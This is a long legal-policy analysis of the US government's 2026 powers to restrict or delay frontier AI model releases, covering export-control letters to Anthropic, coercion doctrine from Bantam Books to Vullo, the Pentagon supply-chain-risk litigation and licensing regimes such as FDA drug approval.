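The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exporting "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. Earlier export control statutes expired unless Congress renewed them, but this one has no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

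The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines exporting as sending a product, software or technology out of the country "in any manner". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If an engineer in Ohio shows the design of a controlled jet engine part to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats her as if she had sent the drawing to India. She could show it to a colleague with a green card, because permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

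Companies can usually check a published list to see whether an export needs a licence. BIS can bypass the list by sending an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security, and the letters often come before public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It was to stay in force until BIS revised or cancelled it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

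Officials can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter more easily than a company can get the licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve is-informed letters, according to S&P Global.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The 2021 text also sets a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. If BIS counted each foreign user of a banned model as one violation, 10,000 users could cost the developer $3 billion. BIS might not count that way, but few executives would risk keeping the model online.

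### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions as the source of his authority. Section 4817 of the Act covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a BIS regulation covers military intelligence.

Under Section 4817, the president leads several departments in identifying the technologies, through a process that must include a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls those technologies and may use interim controls "(such as by informing a person that a license is required for export)", so Congress clearly expected is-informed letters. But it gave the Secretary this power over technology "identified pursuant to" the process, and Lutnick acted against two models that had been out for three days. In the June letter from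 Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

The government could reply that a control is only "interim" if it comes before the slower work is finished. That is a sensible reason for having interim controls, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "identified". The government could also rely on a different section of the Act, which requires the Secretary to set up ways of informing companies individually that they need a licence.

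The military-intelligence regulation fits the facts better, but it doesn't fit the breadth of the order. BIS may use it when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give this concern a factual basis. But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, which the firm calls "without precedent". Officials might answer that someone in Beijing can easily use an account registered in Lisbon. That would help justify a wide ban on customers, but it is a poor reason for cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company can identify.

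Commerce had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a holding category for new technologies, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know which capabilities worry the government, but the process would be slower.

### Does using a hosted model export anything?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that customers reach over the internet. When a user in Toronto types a question, the servers run it through the model's weights (the billions of numbers that the model learned in training) and send back text. The user may receive dangerous advice, but the weights stay on the servers.

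The law depends on which part of this exchange officials regard as the export: the weights, the output or the access.

A model's weights are the easiest part to control. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says they fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. A Biden administration rule had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

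The models' outputs do leave the country, and the Act defines technology to include information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable wrote attack code that a foreign user needed for a controlled hacking tool, the reply might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. Mayer Brown points out that BIS's regulations use the narrower word "required", and that the letter named no item for which the models were needed.

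Even if some outputs are controlled, most are not, and BIS would have no reason to stop Fable from, for example, helping a Canadian with a cover letter. To justify blocking everything, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably keep the dangerous replies from foreigners. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed jailbreak, on which the published evidence favours Anthropic.

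The theory that giving foreign persons access to a model counts as an export is the broadest and the hardest to defend. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits deemed exports to technology and source code, "but not object code", the version of a program that a computer runs, in *§ 734.13 Export* (2025). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. Someone chatting with Fable doesn't see its code or weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

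Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. If distillation lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, giving access resembles giving away the technology, only more slowly. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also laboriously work out a program's source code from its object code, and BIS still exempts object code. That is a good response, but Anthropic would find the subject awkward because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models.

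BIS's past advice is also a problem for the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that those opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, when the letter had been in force for more than two weeks. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill's supporters evidently thought BIS needed the extra power.

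### How strong is the government's case?

On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it holds up at first sight, but stressed that the facts were murky. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, went further and found the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that officials who fear a dangerous export should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that there was an export to stop.

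Officials mostly defended the order by pointing to the danger. That explains why they wanted to restrict the models, but it doesn't establish whether Congress had given them the power to do so.

The Harvard essay is more convincing on that point. Commerce has a strong claim over weights and an arguable one over certain outputs, but only a weak one over all foreign use of a hosted model. Fable went offline because of that weak claim. Still, the Act's definition of an export begins with "includes", which leaves a judge some room to add to it. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, observes that a model answering prompts in real time fits the existing categories "awkwardly" (Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

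### What can a court do?

A company that thinks an agency has misread the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Act, so the Commerce Department doesn't have to follow the usual rulemaking procedure for them, and a company can't sue under the Act to argue that an order is unreasonable.

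That leaves *ultra vires* review, Latin for "beyond the powers". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained how little this offers in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its export blacklist over forced labour. The company argued that the Act's section on blacklists covers threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights abuses.

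The judges refused to suspend the listing. They held that a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and that an ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. They also relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the export control law, unless another law forbids it. They gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security and foreign policy.

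This means that anyone challenging the June letter could lose even if they are right about the law. The objections to treating access as an export rely mostly on careful readings of definitions and regulations, and the court found that kind of argument insufficient. The judges even doubted that *ultra vires* review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations, so BIS's old opinions might not help much. They also refused to draw conclusions from a bill Congress had not yet enacted, which weakens the argument from the Remote Access Security Act.

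The Supreme Court's more recent decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) may help challengers a little, because it ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) considers the consequences for BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". Judges may now be less willing to accept stretched interpretations. But *Loper Bright* was about the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly doesn't apply here, and the *Changji* court had already applied a test more favourable to the government than the old deference.

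The most promising statutory claim may be about free information. Under the law on emergency economic powers, the president can't ban the export of "informational materials", such as publications and films. Congress also wrote this limit into the Export Control Reform Act, although the Harvard essay treats it as one that export control rules lack. A later edition of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* shows the limit repeated in section 4817, under which the Secretary "may not control" the export of technology that the exemption covers.

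The exemption for informational material is at least phrased as a prohibition, as *ultra vires* review requires. But it is unclear whether a model counts as informational material, or whether replies it has not yet generated do. The exemption also has exceptions for some security controls.

Because the exemption removes only review under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can also bring constitutional claims, for example that the government punished its speech or denied it a fair procedure. It could instead ignore the order and defend itself afterwards. Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil fine, so a company would get more procedure by disobeying than by complying, but its executives would risk prison.

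The only known lawsuit over the June letter came from a customer of Anthropic's. Legion, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that Anthropic had cut it off "under threat of enforcement consequences". The alleged threat matters because a customer has to show that the government, rather than a business decision by its supplier, caused its loss.

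Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Although this helped Legion's business, it probably weakened the lawsuit, because judges usually decline to rule on orders no longer in force. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had spent the preceding weeks negotiating.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Under the Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders for national defence and fill them first. Applied to an AI model, this power would give the government priority access backed by law.

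The Act also allows the government to demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could use the power again to get a developer's test results without its cooperation, but this would not let them block the launch.

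In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the disputed limits on military use. At the same time, it threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which was hard to reconcile with treating Claude as essential. The Pentagon chose to apply the label rather than use the Act.

It is unclear whether the other threat would have worked. A company may generally turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic did not offer Claude on those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same product under a different contract. No court has decided whether the Act would allow such an order.

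The Act is even less suited to delaying a public launch. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before using the Act to control its distribution in the civilian market. Congress also grants most of these powers for limited periods, so an administration that used them aggressively might have trouble getting them renewed.

### Emergency powers and government contracts

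The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, lets the president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Its language suits hosted software better than that of export law, because officials can restrict a transaction without proving that anyone released technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

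The Harvard essay nevertheless calls this route "even shakier" than export control for a worldwide ban. The exemption for informational materials applies, and the Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The existing emergency order on information technology covers imports from foreign adversaries, while Fable was an American product that almost everyone abroad could use. A ban on users in a few hostile countries would be easier to defend but would harm a developer much less.

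Procurement is the most ordinary source of pressure. An agency can buy from another company or make early access to new models a term of its contracts, and neither step requires an emergency. Anthropic argued that the administration's ban on its products could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). But procurement pressure works only on companies that want government business, and losing a contract doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model to everyone else.

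Courts have also been more willing to intervene. District judge Rita Lin blocked the ban and the supply chain label on 26 March, within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. In late August she found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to the headline of Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case over a different procurement rule was still pending in Washington.

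### What is a contested power worth?

For a developer deciding whether to refuse a request, the chance of winning in court matters less than how long the case takes. The earlier calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can illustrate this, using the same 13-day wait, a 30-day shutdown and three times as much harm per day of shutdown.

Now suppose the developer sues at once and a judge sides with it, ending the shutdown on day 21. That timeline is optimistic. Lin blocked the ban on Anthropic's products in less than four weeks, but she put her order on hold for another seven days, and that case did not involve export controls.

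| Chance that the judge sides with the developer | Average length of shutdown | Complying is cheaper if the chance of a shutdown is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 14% |
| 50% | 25.5 days | 17% |
| 90% | 21.9 days | 20% |

When a power takes effect immediately and courts take weeks to rule, threatening to use it works nearly as well if its legal basis is doubtful as if it is solid. Even a developer that is 90% sure of winning in court should therefore behave much like one that is sure to lose.

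The threat is limited because export control stops sales to Americans only if the developer can't tell which users are American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider checking users' nationality. A developer with reliable checks could keep serving Americans and would lose only its foreign customers, though they might account for a large share of its sales. It would also have to deny its foreign staff access to the model.

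Using the power also has downsides for the government. The senators wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June shutdown. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials also risk losing in court, and a clear ruling that hosted access is not an export would weaken their position with every developer. This gives them a reason to settle quickly.

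Which developers should worry about controls depends on the standard officials apply. Hoefer distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do from controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. Officials seemed to take the first, narrower approach in June, when they said that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may well have passed that bar, but without a published standard, their developers have to guess whether controls would apply.

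By negotiating, Anthropic got the controls on both models lifted in 18 days, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have. But the settlement left the government's reading of the law untested in court, so the government can still use it against the next company that refuses.

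## When does US law treat a request as coercion?

American courts have long dealt with requests from officials who could use their power against those who refuse. Judges consider whether a reasonable person would have understood the officials to be making a threat. This differs from the compulsion test, which depends on the consequences of refusing, so a company could win in court even if it could have refused without serious harm. But these rulings protect speech, and courts have not settled whether launching an AI model is speech.

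### Three cases about pressure

In the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), four publishers challenged a Rhode Island commission on obscene books. The commission would write to a distributor that most commissioners considered certain titles unsuitable for readers under 18, and ask for his "cooperation". It added that the local police had the list and that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. Whenever he received a notice, the distributor took steps to stop selling the listed books, and a police officer later visited to check that he had done so.

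The commission could not punish anyone and described its notices as advice, but the Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily. It also objected that the commission listed books without notice or a hearing and that no judge reviewed its decisions. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power. The NRA, a gun-rights group, earned money from insurance policies sold to its members. At least one of these policies broke New York law by covering intentional crimes. According to the NRA, the state's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's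 agreed. Vullo then sent letters encouraging all the insurers and banks she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

All nine justices held that the NRA had plausibly alleged coercion, disagreeing with a lower court that had found the letters even-handed and the meeting legitimate enforcement. They said judges must read a mild letter alongside what the official said in private and what she had the power to do. They also held that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. That doesn't make every government favour coercive, since Vullo was offering to overlook violations that could have led to fines.

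Officials may still argue forcefully for what they want. The Supreme Court quoted a 1991 ruling in which a court doubted that officials violate anyone's rights by criticising or embarrassing a company without threatening a sanction.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, concerned whether plaintiffs could prove that government pressure had an effect. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court rejected their request for an injunction by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring the case) because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts or would cause future ones. Some platforms had started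 restricting such posts before the officials contacted them. The dissenters thought the White House's pressure on Facebook was plainly unconstitutional.

A customer that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have the same trouble, because OpenAI wrote that it had chosen a phased release. OpenAI would be in a better position, since it received the request and knows why it agreed.

### The four factors and the GPT-5.6 request

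Lower courts usually consider four factors when they separate persuasion from coercion:

1. The officials' word choice and tone.
2. Whether they have regulatory authority over the recipient.
3. Whether the recipient perceived a threat.
4. Whether the officials referred to adverse consequences.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the list is not exhaustive and that judges often have to examine all the circumstances. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that the factors are only guideposts, SCOTUSblog reported.

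The table applies the factors to the June request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

| Factor | Known | Inferred | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | OpenAI called it a request | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was firmer than the White House offices, if The Information's account is right | The words the officials used |
| Authority | Lutnick ran export controls and had just used them against Anthropic | The White House offices could have asked him to use them again | Whether officials had discussed doing so |
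| How OpenAI took it | It narrowed the launch, objected in public and announced a date after a "green light" | It feared a shutdown like Anthropic's | What its executives expected if they refused |
| Adverse consequences | No published account quotes an official mentioning any | Anthropic's shutdown had made them obvious | Whether anyone mentioned them in private |

OpenAI's case would be strongest on authority. *Vullo* illustrates this factor with a strongly worded letter, which people would take more seriously from a federal prosecutor than from an out-of-state school board. The two White House offices could not block a launch themselves, but Lutnick could at least try to.

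The evidence on OpenAI's reaction is mixed. On launch day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that there was "bad news" and that a limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. His post is good evidence that the request changed what OpenAI did. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show this kind of effect on the platforms. Government lawyers would point to the announcement in which OpenAI presented the phased release as partly its choice.

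The adverse consequences are the hardest part. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, and a threat does not have to be explicit. But Vullo and the Rhode Island commission each linked their request to their powers in the same conversation or letter, and nobody has shown that Lutnick did this. If judges treated every past enforcement action as an implied threat to the next company, officials with enforcement powers could hardly ask for anything.

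A complaint from OpenAI might therefore survive a motion to dismiss, a stage at which judges assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. To win at trial, the company would probably need a message or a witness connecting the request to export controls. It would also have to show that the officials interfered with speech.

### Is launching a model speech?

Coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made this point in her separate opinion in *Vullo* (Hudson, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, 2024). If officials coerced a factory into closing for a week, the owner might have a claim under some other law, but not under these cases.

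The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and argued that the licence requirement restrained his speech in advance. A district court agreed, and in 1999 so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel's ruling protected source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas, but did not extend to object code. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

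Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website, won a similar ruling from the Sixth Circuit in 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code can be expressive but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

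In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to the parts of an AI model. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other. They expect less protection for a model's weights, which they see as similar to object code, because people do not exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers.

They illustrate the distinction with a skyscraper's plans, which have expressive parts and purely functional ones, such as lift shafts. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language. The law is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them.

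The status of weights matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that posts weights for anyone to download is publishing them. OpenAI's customers used GPT-5.6 without receiving its weights, so OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the model's outputs.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text produced with a model as the user's speech. They cite Peter Salib, who argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, and, on the other side, Eugene Volokh, who emphasises the rights of listeners, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. But if the speech belongs to users, they are the ones injured when it is restricted. OpenAI would be arguing that officials had restricted its customers' speech by making them use an older model for about two more weeks, which is a rather weak complaint.

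The officials' purpose would also weaken a coercion claim by OpenAI. Vullo disliked the NRA's views and the Rhode Island commission disliked the books' content, whereas officials in June 2026 were worried about hacking. Judges are more willing to accept limits that target what software does, as *Corley* illustrates. A developer would have a much better claim if officials wanted to change the views expressed in a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand this as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". Altman never explained the "many changes" OpenAI made during its talks with officials, but there is no evidence that they concerned political content.

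If launching a model counts as speech, informal requests could be harder to defend than a formal licence. Mark and Scher classify limits on releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, and expect courts to allow them if Congress authorises the scheme and the scheme has proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Censors had to decide within a short, fixed period and go to court themselves to ban a film. No law sets a deadline for an informal request to delay a launch or requires officials to justify it to a judge.

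### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits over military use of its models raised the related question of whether officials had punished the company for what it said or for what it refused to do. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree and said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on the 26th.

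At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label the same day and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, each with its own procedure for court review, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

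To prove retaliation in California, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin ruled for Anthropic, largely because of what officials had written. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump called it "woke". A four-page Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it a top-secret clearance. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after announcing the label and said the two sides were "very close". Lin found that hard to reconcile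 with a fear of sabotage.

The government's best argument was that it had responded to Anthropic's refusal, not its speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, argues that punishing someone for declining to take part in something they object to is not automatically a punishment for speech. However, it considers the insults from Trump and Hegseth close to an admission that speech was part of the reason.

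The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also thought Anthropic's interests "seem primarily financial" and saw no proof that the designation had chilled its speech, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

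Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation on 25 September. They concluded that it stemmed from the company's refusal to accept contract terms and not from its speech, as summarized in the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

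The two courts were partly interpreting different laws. The statute Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The statute before the Washington court covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system. The majority held that manipulating something can mean controlling it skilfully, without any bad motive. The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She read the majority's logic as making any contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

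The difference between the statutes does not explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and that disagreement may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

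Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer punished for declining to delay a model might have no First Amendment claim in that circuit, because declining looks more like rejecting a contract term than like speech. The developer's public criticism is better protected. OpenAI's written objection to the June process was ordinary speech about government policy, and officials who punished the company for publishing it would risk a lawsuit like the one Lin decided.

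### When is a request a final decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act offers a way to challenge the government without proving that anyone restricted speech, but it generally allows challenges only to a "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making rather than be tentative, and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

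An action can meet both conditions without looking like an order. In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that a water project threatened endangered fish. The opinion was advice to another agency, but that agency risked penalties for ignoring it, so the Court treated the opinion as final.

Even a social media post can count as final agency action, which courts can review. In the Northern District of California, the government argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant his ban on doing business with Anthropic literally, because he plainly lacked the authority to impose it. Judge Lin replied that exempting unauthorized actions from review would defeat the purpose of reviewing whether agencies act lawfully. She noted that the post took effect "immediately", came from the head of the department and left contractors no choice. She also gave weight to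 the Pentagon's ability to enforce the ban quietly by not awarding violators future contracts.

The GPT-5.6 request might meet the first condition, because officials had evidently decided what they wanted by the time OpenAI limited its launch. The second condition is harder to meet, because OpenAI would not have broken any law by launching to everyone. By saying that "no such permission is required or granted", a White House official also gave the government a good legal defence, which is that its request had no legal consequences. In the 1970s, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about voluntary limits on steel imports.

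OpenAI could answer that Lutnick's power to shut down its models was as real as the Pentagon's power over contractors. But Hegseth had publicly given companies an order, and Lin relied heavily on his wording. She thought it was a close question whether even his instruction to his own department to designate Anthropic was final by itself.

The lack of a written decision makes all of this harder. Judges normally review an agency's action on the record of documents behind it, and a thin record can help the challenger. The Pentagon had to produce its file on Anthropic, and Lin noticed that the four-page memo containing its whole rationale came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. A phone call may leave no memo, stated reason or agreed date, and it may be unclear who made the decision. OpenAI heard from two White House offices and from Lutnick, who wanted several agencies to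 sign off. The Act doesn't cover the president, and lawyers could dispute which White House offices count as agencies.

Commerce's June letter to Anthropic was written, signed and binding, so it had none of these defects. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from this kind of review.

A developer facing such a letter could still claim that the government had denied it a fair procedure. Lin held that, unless there was real urgency, the Pentagon should have told Anthropic about the accusation, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before acting. This argument doesn't depend on speech, so it might help a company given 90 minutes to withdraw a model, though officials would say they were dealing with an emergency. The argument wouldn't help a company that had only received a request, because the government would not yet have taken anything from it.

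### Why a developer may not sue

Publishers brought *Bantam Books*, the NRA brought *Vullo*, and social media users brought *Murthy*. The companies under pressure, which were a book distributor, insurers and the social media platforms, complied or stayed out of court. According to the NRA's complaint in *Vullo*, the chairman of one insurance broker, Lockton, made a "distraught" phone call to the NRA to explain that Lockton was cutting ties for fear of losing its New York licence. Lockton later settled with the regulator and paid a $7 million fine.

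Lawsuits are also slow. Anthropic's Washington case took 200 days from filing to judgment, even on an expedited schedule, while the whole GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. A challenge to the preview would probably have become moot before a judge heard it. Winning on the law also doesn't guarantee a remedy. After its unanimous victory in 2024, the NRA lost again in the Second Circuit in 2025, because officials are generally immune from damages unless the law was already clear. Nearly eight years after Vullo's meeting with Lloyd's, the Supreme Court was considering whether to take the case again, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* (2026).

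Even a company that expects to win a lawsuit has to consider how its customers will react. The Northern District of California noted that more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's actions, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's measures caused that alarm, not the lawsuit, but suing would still attract publicity that a developer has so far avoided by quietly agreeing to a short delay.

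To claim coercion in court, OpenAI would also have to contradict its public statements. It said that accepting the limited preview was the best path to a wide release, and Altman later spoke fairly warmly of the talks. The company would have to argue that it agreed because it feared the officials who would soon be reviewing its next model.

Losing a lawsuit can leave the whole industry worse off. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to remove its supply chain risk label, and the case produced a broad definition of that term, which CCIA fears could be used to coerce other contractors. A developer that challenged a launch request and lost might similarly leave officials with a ruling that such requests are lawful.

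Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts six days after the formal designation. When its newest models went offline three months later because of Lutnick's letter, the company negotiated instead of suing. If even a developer that had already sued the government preferred to negotiate over a launch, the lack of lawsuits from other developers is poor evidence that they felt free to refuse.

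## How do licences work in other industries?

Licensing laws generally settle in advance the questions that AI developers had to guess at in 2026, such as who decides and how long they may take. For example, a drug company that thinks a regulator wrongly rejected its product has the regulator's reasons in writing and can challenge the decision in a court specified by statute, without having to prove that anybody threatened it.

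These laws vary widely, though. Four American examples cover much of the range: the rules on new drugs, aircraft designs and large mergers, and the licences companies needed in the 1990s to export encryption software.

### New drugs

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company submits its laboratory work, the results of its human trials, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. FDA reviewers then judge whether the drug is safe for the use on the label and whether well-controlled trials provide substantial evidence that it works.

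The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a new drug application, although under agreements with the industry the agency aims to decide most standard applications in about ten months. If the FDA is late, the company still can't sell the drug. Selling it without approval is a crime, and the government can seize the stock. A company whose application fails gets a letter listing the problems, which it can fix before applying again. It can also ask for a hearing and challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

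Under the original 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

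By then Merrell had given thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, a practice the law barely regulated. This limited release harmed some American babies, even though Kelsey never approved the drug for general sale.

### Aircraft designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft before it certifies individual planes. The manufacturer submits its drawings, calculations and test results, and the FAA compares them with published airworthiness standards. Some of these standards are concrete, such as the requirement that everybody on a full airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits.

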